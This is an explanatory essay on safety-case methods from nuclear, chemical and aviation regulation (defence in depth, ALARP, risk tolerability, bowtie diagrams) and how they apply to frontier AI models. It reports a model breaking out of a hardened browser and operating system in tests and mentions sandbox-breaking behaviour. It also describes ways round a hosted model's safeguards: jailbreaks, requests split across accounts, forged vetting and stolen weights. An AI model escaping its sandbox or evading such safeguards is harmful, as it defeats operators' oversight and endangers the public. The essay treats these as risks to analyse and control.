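# Safety Assurance When the Hazard Is Present: Methods from Nuclear, Chemical and Aviation Safety, and Their Use for AI

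## Why some industries argue that a hazard is controlled, not absent

Safety assurance is the work of showing, before anything has gone wrong, that a dangerous activity is safe enough to continue. Nuclear power stations, chemical works and airlines have done this for decades, under regulators who can withhold a licence. They acknowledge that the hazard is present, as with the radioactive fuel in a reactor or the petrol in a depot, and argue that enough reliable controls stand between it and the public. Until recently, companies building the most capable AI models argued that their models lacked the ability to do catastrophic harm. They have now given up part of that claim for their strongest models, so they too need to argue that the hazard is controlled.

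### Hazard, risk, barrier

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international safety standard and applies it to AI. A barrier is a control that can by itself stop or limit a chain of events leading to harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the barriers in place, and it is never zero. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

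| | Reactor fuel | Petrol tank | Aircraft in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Radioactive material that goes on producing heat after shutdown | Thousands of tonnes of flammable liquid | Seventy tonnes of airliner at over 800 km/h |
| Risk | Chance of a release in a year, with the harm it would do | Chance of a spill that catches fire, with the harm it would do | Chance of a crash per hour flown, with the deaths it would cause |
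| One barrier | Emergency cooling | A valve that shuts off the inflow when the tank is full | A second engine that can keep the aircraft up alone |
| Residual risk | Cooling fails and the containment building leaks | The valve sticks and the vapour meets a spark | Both engines stop |
| Claim of the safety case | Harmful releases are rare enough to accept | Fires that reach the neighbours are rare enough to accept | Fatal crashes are rare enough to accept |

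Engineers try to remove a hazard before they try to control it. A chemical plant, for example, can store less of a toxic gas or switch to a less hazardous substance. But these measures soon reach a limit, because the property that makes a product useful is often what makes it hazardous. Petrol has to burn to work as a fuel. Similarly, an AI model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair its systems, but the same skill would help a thief break into them.

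### Defence in depth, level by level

Reactor designers assume that equipment will break and that people will make mistakes. They therefore use several independent layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, so that safety never depends on a single layer, however good it is. The International Atomic Energy Agency set out a five-level scheme for this in the 1990s.

1. Prevent. Designers leave wide margins, builders check their welds, and operators keep temperature and pressure inside set limits, so that most faults never start.
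2. Detect. Instruments pick up a drift, say a fall in coolant pressure, and control systems bring the plant back to normal or shut it down.
3. Control. If a coolant pipe breaks anyway, emergency systems inject water to keep the fuel covered. Designers have worked through such accidents in advance and sized the equipment for them.
4. Limit. The fuel has begun to melt, or soon will. The aim now is to keep the radioactive material inside the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor.
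5. Respond. Material has escaped, and the authorities outside the fence tell people to shelter, take iodine tablets or leave.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the first three levels failed. A valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation got out.

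People can disagree about how much protection each layer must provide. American fire rules required the cables that control emergency shutdown to have insulation that lasts an hour. After a safety review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Indian Point plant near New York use insulation that lasts 24 minutes, and opponents challenged the exemption in court. Both sides accepted that the reactor was hazardous, but they disagreed about whether the remaining protection was enough.

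### How the safety case came out of nuclear licensing

In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. Parliament passed a licensing act in 1959 and a fuller Nuclear Installations Act in 1965. Through the 1960s government inspectors had to decide, station by station, whether to license commercial reactors. The designs kept changing, so a fixed rulebook would have been out of date almost at once. Instead, operators had to explain why their plants were safe, and inspectors tested the explanations.

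Other British industries adopted the method after disasters. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and regulations of 1984 required operators of the most hazardous sites to submit written safety reports. The fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men in 1988, and from 1992 the law required a safety case for every offshore installation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the wider spread to dissatisfaction with the detailed design rules used in energy, petrochemicals and transport. After the accidents of the 1960s to 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without assessing its system as a whole. Defence, aerospace and makers of self-driving cars have since adopted safety cases too, although there is little evidence that they reduce accidents.

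Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a petrol depot, the objective might be to keep the frequency of fires that reach the neighbours below a stated limit. UK law also requires the operator to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The arguments explain why the tank's barriers meet the objective. The evidence would include test records for the shut-off valve, and the scope would name the depot, the fuel and the filling rate that the argument covers. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

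A safety case can argue either that a hazard is present but controlled or that it is absent. The early drafts of safety cases for AI argued that it was absent.

### The inability argument

An inability argument claims that an AI model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with every safeguard removed. The fullest early version is in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute wrote to address the risk of cyberattacks. They chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood argument available, and because developers already relied on it, often without stating it explicitly. The paper also describes two other arguments. A control argument claims that safeguards stop the model from doing harm, and a trustworthiness argument claims that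 the model could do harm but consistently behaves well.

The template starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims until a test can settle each one.

The developer first lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and picks the easiest ones. In one, the model lets a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model cannot do this, harder attacks are presumably out of reach too. The developer then turns the scenario into proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The developer can run the tests automatically, run them with a human overseer, or measure how much the model improves people's own performance. A score below the apprentice's supports the claim of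 inability.

This procedure does not cover entirely new kinds of attack, because testers cannot write tests for methods nobody has thought of. For those attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release and a promise to revise the safety case.

The argument depends on inferring what a model could do in the world from its performance on a task suite, so the suite has to resemble real attacks and the testers have to get the best out of the model. Goemans and colleagues include these conditions in the diagram as separate claims that need their own support. The argument also holds only for a limited time. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows a margin for a year of better prompting and software tools and for some further training, and must write a new case once progress has used up the margin.

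### How the argument fails

The argument fails most plainly when the model passes the tests. The template uses the easiest harmful scenarios as tests so that a poor result will also cover the harder ones. A good result therefore removes the support for all of them. It does not prove that the model could do the damage in the real world, where an attacker needs more than the ability to solve exercises, but it leaves the developer with no grounds for saying that the model could not.

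A test also stops distinguishing apprentice-level models from expert-level ones once every new model scores near the maximum. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's strongest model at the time, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a replacement test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

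A saturated test may also leave the developer with no verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated covert influence campaign in which a version of the model trained without the usual refusals scored in the range of a harm threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. That reading seems fair, but an inconclusive result cannot support an inability argument, which needs a negative one.

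### What developers now concede

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give weapon-makers help at the level its policy called ASL-3, and it released the model under ASL-3 safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Anthropic's current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

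On 1 September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Three weeks later Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, citing weaknesses that limit its ability to replace scarce expertise.

OpenAI went through a similar sequence in cybersecurity. It announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach "High", the level below "Critical" in its safety policy. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September the company concluded that it was. A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them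 without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a stated goal. Besides the benchmarks, OpenAI cited expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The newest declarations date from November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The commentator thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2. No plan that expert teams produced with it scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but 13 of the 16 participants in one exercise said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without it. thezvi agrees with the decision and asks what score would have changed it. This is worth asking because a claim that a model can't do something is hard to check if nobody has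 said beforehand what would refute it.

Inability arguments therefore now apply at a higher capability level, and a developer may need one for CB-2 alongside a control argument for CB-1. Developers now declare some thresholds met without waiting for a test. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing the day after the November release that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on what it expected from future models.

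A threshold of this kind measures the hazard, much as a depot's records give the tonnage of petrol. Touzet and colleagues stress that capabilities are sources of risk, and that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, which must also account for who the attackers are, what they want and how the harm would occur. Knowing that a model is at CB-1 is not enough to judge how likely a catastrophe is, because that depends on the barriers.

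### A hosted model with four safeguards

Suppose a company runs a large model on its own servers and sells access over the internet. We will call this the hosted model. The company concedes that the model could give a moderately skilled person some help towards causing mass harm. Because it hosts the model, the company can change a safeguard overnight or close an account. If it had published the model's files for anyone to copy, it could never recall them.

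The company relies on four safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. A classifier, a separate program, scans users' messages and the model's replies and blocks exchanges that look dangerous. The company vets accounts to establish who a customer is before granting looser limits, for instance to a vaccine laboratory. It also monitors for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and staff ban the accounts responsible.

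Real products come close to this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying model under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for organisations that have passed a verification programme. When Fable's classifiers block a request in these fields, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic has also announced that it blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports.

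The levels of defence in depth fit the hosted model only roughly. Vetting is a form of prevention, the classifier both detects and controls, and a ban limits what a user can still obtain. The last level, response, is mostly the job of the police and public health services, over which the company has no authority. The example also leaves out harm that a model might cause without a malicious user, which OpenAI treats as a separate pathway with its own safeguards.

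No single safeguard here is strong enough to support the argument on its own. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards have to stop the remaining 8.5%. For the hosted model, the residual risk is that someone gets past all four safeguards, or pieces together enough from answers that none of them would block, and then causes the harm. The model's safety case has to argue that this is unlikely enough to accept.

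## Deciding how much risk is tolerable

A company that calls a catastrophe "unlikely enough to accept" needs to define "enough" before it does any calculation. Otherwise, it can pick a standard that its product already meets. British safety regulators have used such a standard for decades. They set an upper limit on the risk and, below that limit, expect the duty-holder to keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

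### The legal test

The duty took its present form in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road, part of which had collapsed and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave a measure out only by showing a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act in most workplaces, applies the same test under the name ALARP.

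The test of gross disproportion weights the comparison towards safety. A measure that costs £2 million and brings benefits worth £1 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under ALARP the duty-holder must adopt it unless a cost of twice the benefit is grossly disproportionate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

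HSE has no formula for the cases in between. Its nuclear inspectors have used multiples that HSE submitted in 1987 to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The costs of a safety measure can reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times the benefits for high risks to the public.

### Three regions of risk

The same inquiry led HSE to publish its tolerability framework, which sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses HSE's boundaries for an individual's risk of death and adds one for large nuclear accidents.

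| Yearly chance of | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death, for one worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death, for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Radiation accidents at one site killing 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Arguments that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) apply below the upper limit. In the tolerable region, people put up with a risk for the benefits of the activity, provided that the duty-holder has made the risk ALARP. Above the limit the activity must stop, however much it would cost to reduce the risk further. ONR makes one exception for old installations that fail a modern limit. The operator may continue only by showing that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term, and inspectors then look for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise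 ONR considers closing the plant. In the lowest region the duty-holder is still legally required to keep the risk ALARP, but inspectors do not press for further reductions.

The public's limit is ten times stricter than the workers' because workers have chosen the job and are paid for it, while people living nearby usually haven't chosen the risk. The limit on large accidents reflects HSE's view that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each.

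### Good practice and ability to pay

Most ALARP decisions involve no arithmetic. Inspectors compare the duty-holder's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning the measures HSE has recognised as satisfying the law after discussion with employers, unions and suppliers. A warehouse owner who fits the guard rails described in HSE's guidance does not have to calculate anyone's chance of falling.

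HSE warns duty-holders not to assume that a measure is good practice merely because everyone uses it. HSE must also evaluate a stricter standard before it binds a whole industry, even if a few firms have already adopted it. When a technology is too new for any recognised practice to fit, duty-holders follow existing practice as far as it applies, then weigh each further measure from first principles. If several options pass the test, they must choose the one that leaves the lowest residual risk, even when a less protective option is much cheaper.

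HSE disregards the duty-holder's size and finances and the viability of the project, so a struggling firm cannot offer its neighbours less protection than a rich one. ONR applies the same rule to nuclear sites. The calculation does include the cost of the measure itself, including installation, maintenance and the production lost during a shutdown. An operator can therefore include a month's lost output, but cannot reject the measure because the loss would bankrupt it.

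### A worked cost test

Suppose the operator of a petrol depot can install a second shut-off system that would last 20 years. The system would reduce the frequency of an accident that kills 10 people from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10,000 a year.

- Reduction in frequency: 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009 a year
- Deaths averted: 0.0009 × 10 people × 20 years = 0.18
- Benefit, at an assumed £2 million for each death averted: £360,000
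- Highest cost the operator must bear, with a disproportion factor of ten: £3.6 million

A system that costs £2 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test by a wide margin, yet on these figures the operator has to install it. If the multiplier is two, the ceiling on required spending drops to £720,000 and the operator can refuse. The outcome therefore depends on the multiplier, which is a matter of judgement. Discounting matters much less, since HSE's effective rate for safety benefits, 1.5% a year, lowers the £360,000 to roughly £310,000.

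Before doing this calculation, the operator must check that no one's individual risk exceeds the upper limit. If the ten victims lived beside the depot and never left home, each would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death every year, ten times the limit for the public. The operator could not then use the system's price to justify operating without it. The calculation is appropriate if the victims would be any ten of several thousand passers-by, each exposed only briefly.

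HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for an ALARP decision, or as a reason to fall below existing good practice. It also wants duty-holders to vary the uncertain inputs and check whether the conclusion changes, especially when they use the analysis to justify not taking a safety measure.

### The framework under review

The British government is now reconsidering parts of this system. A taskforce under the economist John Fingleton concluded in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the nuclear industry and its regulators had turned ALARP into a requirement that only tightens. Its main example is the one-in-a-million boundary. Under the standard model of radiation harm, each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of death, so a risk of one in a million corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year. ONR made that dose its benchmark for people living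 near a site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural and medical sources, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. According to the taskforce, operators treated the benchmark as a target and spent heavily on reductions that had no meaningful effect on health.

The taskforce also wanted to replace gross disproportion with a plainer test of proportionality. This proposal had some judicial support. In *Quantum v Baker*, which the law firm Burges Salmon cites, a Supreme Court judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers and aimed to settle the change by the end of 2026. The government said it was not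 reviewing the tolerability framework itself, only how the nuclear sector applies it.

HSE is reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors and republishing the framework, but does not intend to change the framework's principles. ONR's draft also keeps the boundaries. It renames the lower one from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level". Under the draft, inspectors should not treat this level as a target. Anyone who borrows this system for AI can therefore rely on the three regions with some confidence, but the multiplier may change.

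### Targets for reactors and aircraft

Other regulators set their targets at different points in the accident. The American nuclear regulator has a goal of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Core damage comes before any release to the public, and the containment building may still hold, as it did at Three Mile Island. If the world's roughly 400 operating reactors had core-damage accidents at exactly that rate, there would be one about every 25 years.

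Aviation's best-known figure looks far stricter. American and European regulators expect any failure condition that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once per billion flight hours. They derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. The severity of a failure also determines how rigorously engineers must check the software involved.

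An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, with all 100 conditions exactly at the limit, has a yearly chance of about 3 in 10,000 of being lost to a system fault. That is the same order of magnitude as the reactor goal. The one-in-a-billion limit looks much stricter because it applies to each hour of flight and each kind of failure separately. An AI developer could produce an equally small figure by measuring risk per conversation. If the hosted model handles a billion conversations a month, a failure rate of one in a billion per conversation means about one failure a month.

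### Applying the test to AI

There is no agreed upper limit on risk from the hosted model. The British limits on risk to individuals cannot simply be applied to it, because regulators wrote them for hazards that threaten a limited number of people, and an engineered pandemic could threaten anyone. The limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. If all eight billion people faced that risk, no one would be over the limit, but the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year.

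ONR's limit for accidents that kill 100 or more comes closer, but it puts 100 deaths and 100 million deaths in the same class. It also applies to one site at a time. If each of ten AI companies had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of enabling such an attack, the total yearly chance would be about 1 in 10,000.

Most of the people at risk are neither employees nor customers of the AI company. ALARP can handle this, because British employers already owe a duty to outsiders, and the limit on risk to the public is stricter than the limit for workers. It is harder to settle who should decide whether a model's benefits justify a risk to people who never agreed to it. Fingleton's taskforce argued that government should define tolerability for nuclear power, because the definition is a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks. AI companies have so far largely made that judgement themselves.

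AI also has no settled good practice. Refusal training and classifiers are common, but HSE warns that even universal practice may not be good practice, and no regulator has examined these safeguards and declared that they satisfy a legal duty, as HSE does with guard rails. A developer therefore has to justify its safeguards from first principles. For a hazard this severe, that would normally mean a cost-benefit analysis, but the possible toll makes the analysis unstable.

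Suppose a new safeguard would cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people to a tenth of its present level. The depot calculation, with the same £2 million per death and factor of ten, then gives the most the company must spend on the safeguard each year.

| Yearly chance of the attack, before and after | Expected deaths averted a year | Highest yearly cost the company must bear |
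|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, falling to 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | £180 billion |
| 1 in 10,000, falling to 1 in 100,000 | 90 | £1.8 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000, falling to 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.9 | £18 million |

Nobody has the data to rule out two of these rows. HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences, and it regards using a larger multiplier for larger risks as partial compensation for imprecise calculations, but a multiplier of ten cannot make up for a starting estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten thousand.

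The calculation still settles some cases. A safeguard that costs £5 million a year and actually cuts the risk to a tenth of its previous level passes on every row, so a company can't cite uncertainty as a reason for leaving it out. But the calculation gives no usable answer for expensive measures, such as withholding a model for a year, which are the ones developers and their critics argue about most.

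### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

The capability thresholds in the last section, such as Anthropic's CB-1, describe what a model can do, while a risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood of harm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. A month later, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested a form for such a limit in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). For example, a developer might promise that its model will raise the chance of criminals causing a stated amount of economic damage by no more than a stated number of percentage points.

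Koessler and her co-authors thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to guide companies' daily decisions. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also thought regulators had more legitimacy than companies to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

In April 2025, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the policies took the first step of stating how much residual risk the company considered acceptable, and none described a process for estimating that risk. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who wrote the paper, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers have long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, but were writing for themselves.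 They want each company to estimate its total risk, including dangers that nobody has yet identified, and to stop when the risk exceeds the expected benefit.

Collman and colleagues illustrate the gap with highly persuasive AI. Anthropic had left this danger out of its commitments, arguing that nobody yet understood it well enough. They reply that a company could leave it out if it first showed that the risk of catastrophe was below a stated percentage. Poor understanding does not justify the omission, because it makes the possible risk larger.

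Critics could object that any such figure would be a guess. Collman and colleagues expect critics to attack the numbers and welcome this, because people can dispute and correct a published guess. That is a good answer to the charge of false precision, but it does not show that a company could produce an estimate stable enough to base a decision on. The table above suggests that for the worst harms it could not.

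Nuclear practice offers another reply to Collman and colleagues, who cite mature industries as places where engineers quantify the risk of catastrophe. ONR tells inspectors not to expect a detailed calculation in every safety case, and it does not allow operators to justify a period of heightened risk by numbers alone. Mature regulators thus rely less on calculation than the criticism implies. But ONR still expects enough information to compare the risk with an existing limit. An AI developer can argue in words that its risk is below a limit only if someone has set one.

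The approach that Koessler and her co-authors recommend fills this gap only if companies carry out all of it. A capability threshold with no risk threshold behind it triggers safeguards but doesn't show whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Collman and colleagues reviewed policy versions published up to March 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and one of the changes concerns when a company should stop.

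### The competition clause

The March 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if a model needed the safeguards it called ASL-3 and the company could not put them in place. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had already deleted an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Version 3.0 (February 2026) weakened the commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

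The clause fails the ALARP test if it is read as a commercial argument. Revenue lost during a pause is a legitimate cost, like lost output at a chemical works, but the company can weigh it only when the risk is below the upper limit. HSE does not consider whether the company would fall behind or go under, because that concerns the company's own finances. Nor can a company defend a missing safeguard on the grounds that its rivals lack it too.

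A better defence of the clause is that the public may end up in more danger if a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead. When HSE applies ALARP, it accounts for risks that a safety measure moves elsewhere. If a factory installs fans that blow workshop fumes into the street, HSE subtracts the new risk to passers-by from the benefit to the workers. A developer could likewise subtract the risk that a pause would shift to its rivals' models from the benefit of pausing.

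The comparison is imperfect because a rival, unlike fumes blown by a fan, makes its own decisions and should answer for them. To support the comparison, the developer would also have to estimate how much ground the rival would gain, how much weaker the rival's safeguards are, and how much danger the developer's own model would add without a pause. A narrow lead in capability establishes none of these. In 2025, Collman and colleagues knew of no published analysis in which Anthropic had weighed the risk it was causing against the risk it was averting.

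Above the upper limit, even a well-supported argument of this kind would not be enough. ONR's allowance for old plants is closest to the clause, but it depends on a plan to reduce the risk and on a regulator that can order a shutdown. ONR does not accept a short period of exposure as the only justification for higher risk, and it warns inspectors about operators who keep extending the period. A race between companies has no fixed end. A new model is also more like a new reactor than an old one, and ONR expects new reactors to meet the limit from the start.

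Fingleton's taskforce found a similar problem in Britain's defence and decommissioning work. Each duty-holder answers only for the hazards it controls, so a delay to safety improvements at a dockyard can raise the risk to submarines at sea without anyone being responsible for the total risk. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended putting one body in charge of the combined risk, with the power to direct the organisations that create it. It did not propose that each duty-holder relax its own standard to allow for the others.

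## Mapping threats, barriers and consequences with a bowtie diagram

Once a duty-holder knows the limit it has to meet, it must work out how its hazard could harm people and what would prevent that. Chemical companies and aviation regulators often set this out in a bowtie diagram. The top event, the moment when the operator loses control of the hazard, is at the centre. A line runs into it from the left for each threat that could cause it, and lines run out to the right towards the possible consequences. Each barrier is drawn on the line it would block.

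The chemical industry's guidance is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), written by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) with the Energy Institute, a professional body in London. CCPS is an American industry body founded after the disasters at Mexico City and Bhopal. The book belongs to a series on techniques that are not yet standard practice, so its rules are expert advice rather than a binding standard.

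### Drawing the diagram

CCPS works through a case study in eight steps. For a petrol depot they might run as follows.

1. Name the hazard: petrol in a storage tank.
2. Choose the top event: the tank overflows. The UK CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, describes a top event as "an undesirable but recoverable event". Petrol on the ground fits, because nobody is hurt yet. A fire does not fit, because it is already a consequence.
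3. List the consequences: the vapour catches fire and kills people nearby, or petrol soaks into the groundwater.
4. List the threats: a pipeline delivers more petrol than the tank has room for.
5. Place the preventive barriers: an automatic system closes the inlet valve when the level gets too high.
6. Place the mitigating barriers: a wall around the tank holds the spill.
7. Add degradation factors, the conditions that weaken a barrier, and the controls on them. The level switch might stick, and a routine test would reveal it.
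8. Record the details of each barrier, such as who is responsible for it, and review the whole diagram.

The UK CAA's *Bowtie elements* lists nearly the same steps but puts threats before consequences. The order matters little compared with the choice of top event, which determines which side of the diagram each barrier falls on.

### The test of a barrier

CCPS accepts a control as a barrier only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective barrier on the left of the diagram can stop the threat completely without help from any other barrier, while one on the right need only reduce the harm. An independent barrier does not fail because of the threat, or together with another barrier on the same line. *Bow Tie Methodology*, from Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, gives the example of a system that runs on engine power, which cannot protect against engine failure.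 A barrier is auditable if it has a performance standard and someone can check that it works.

An active barrier must also detect the problem, decide what to do and act. At the depot, a switch detects the rising petrol, a controller decides that the level is too high, and a valve closes. The valve alone is not a barrier, because it would stay open without the switch and the controller. This part of the test does not apply to passive barriers such as the wall, which work without any action.

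Training, procedures and policies usually do not count as barriers, because they do not themselves detect a problem, decide what to do and act. A training course cannot detect a rising level or close a valve, but it makes an operator more likely to respond correctly to an alarm. It therefore belongs on the diagram as a control on a degradation factor, attached to the barrier it supports. People can still form part or all of a barrier, as when a worker walks round the site, finds a leak, decides what to do and closes a valve.

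Diagrams fill up quickly when nobody applies such rules. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a conference paper with the same title as the book, reproduce a drilling contractor's bowtie with 20 preventive and 32 mitigating "barriers". They warn that managers who see so many barriers can come to believe that an accident cannot happen. Under the rules, each threat typically has between one and five barriers. Cowley, Scanlon and colleagues (2018), in slides about the book, say the contractor's entries were probably all important, but most of them only supported a small number of real barriers.

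Some analysts inflate the number of barriers by splitting one barrier into its parts. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method* gives the example of gas detection, an operator's assessment and an emergency shutdown, which together make one barrier. Another common mistake is to draw "human error" as a threat. Cowley and colleagues advise asking which barrier the error would defeat and drawing the error as a degradation factor on that barrier.

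Johnson and colleagues also advise against scoring the condition of barriers with numbers, because scoring systems become complicated and people learn to game them. They prefer a few colours, such as green for a working barrier and red for a missing one. Assigning numerical credit to barriers requires a separate method, layer of protection analysis.

### An aviation example

*Bow tie methodology description of examples*, published by Britain's Military Aviation Authority, includes a bowtie for mid-air collisions. The hazard is two or more aircraft flying near each other in Class G airspace, where pilots are responsible for keeping clear of one another. The top event is the loss of safe separation between two of them.

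Suppose the threat is that two pilots have planned routes that cross at the same height. As a preventive barrier, a controller could see the aircraft converging on radar, judge that they will pass too close and tell one pilot to turn. If that fails, a collision-avoidance system in the cockpit can pick up signals from the other aircraft's transponder, a radio device that reports its height, and tell the pilot to climb or descend. The system and the pilot's response together form a mitigating barrier, because the aircraft are already too close when they act.

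One degradation factor for the cockpit system is a switched-off transponder on the other aircraft. The controller's radar may then show no height for that aircraft either, so this one factor can weaken a barrier on each side of the diagram. The two barriers are less independent than they look, which an analyst would discover only by writing down what each one needs to detect the danger.

Civil aviation has a larger collection. In May 2014, the UK CAA released 24 template bowties for airlines, airports and others to adapt (HeliHub, 2014). Groups of about six to eight people developed them in workshops with experienced facilitators, according to the UK CAA's *How were the bowtie templates created*. A template covering ice, runway contamination and wildlife contains entries such as "airmanship" and "Flt Crew awareness" (UK CAA, 2014). These would probably fail the test CCPS published four years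 later, because they describe qualities of a good crew, not an action the crew takes at a particular moment.

Some degradation factors, such as tiredness, could weaken almost every barrier that involves a person. The UK CAA's *Access the bowtie templates* explains that repeating generic factors on every barrier would spoil the diagrams, so the regulator drew three separate "umbrella" bowties for technical, human and environmental factors.

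### A bowtie for the hosted model

The hazard is that the hosted model could help a moderately skilled person work towards causing mass harm. The top event is the model giving someone usable help of this kind. The left side might then look like this.

| Threat | Preventive barriers | Degradation factors | Controls on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with an ordinary account asks for dangerous help | The model refuses; the classifier blocks the exchange | Jailbreaks; wording unlike anything in the classifier's training data | Tests with new jailbreaks; regular retraining |
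| An impostor applies for a laboratory's looser limits | Account vetting | Forged documents; a hurried reviewer | A call to the laboratory; a second reviewer |
| Someone collects the help in harmless-looking pieces | Monitoring, with a ban before the last piece | Questions spread over several accounts | Linking accounts that share a device or payment card |
| A thief copies the model's files | None of the four safeguards | | |

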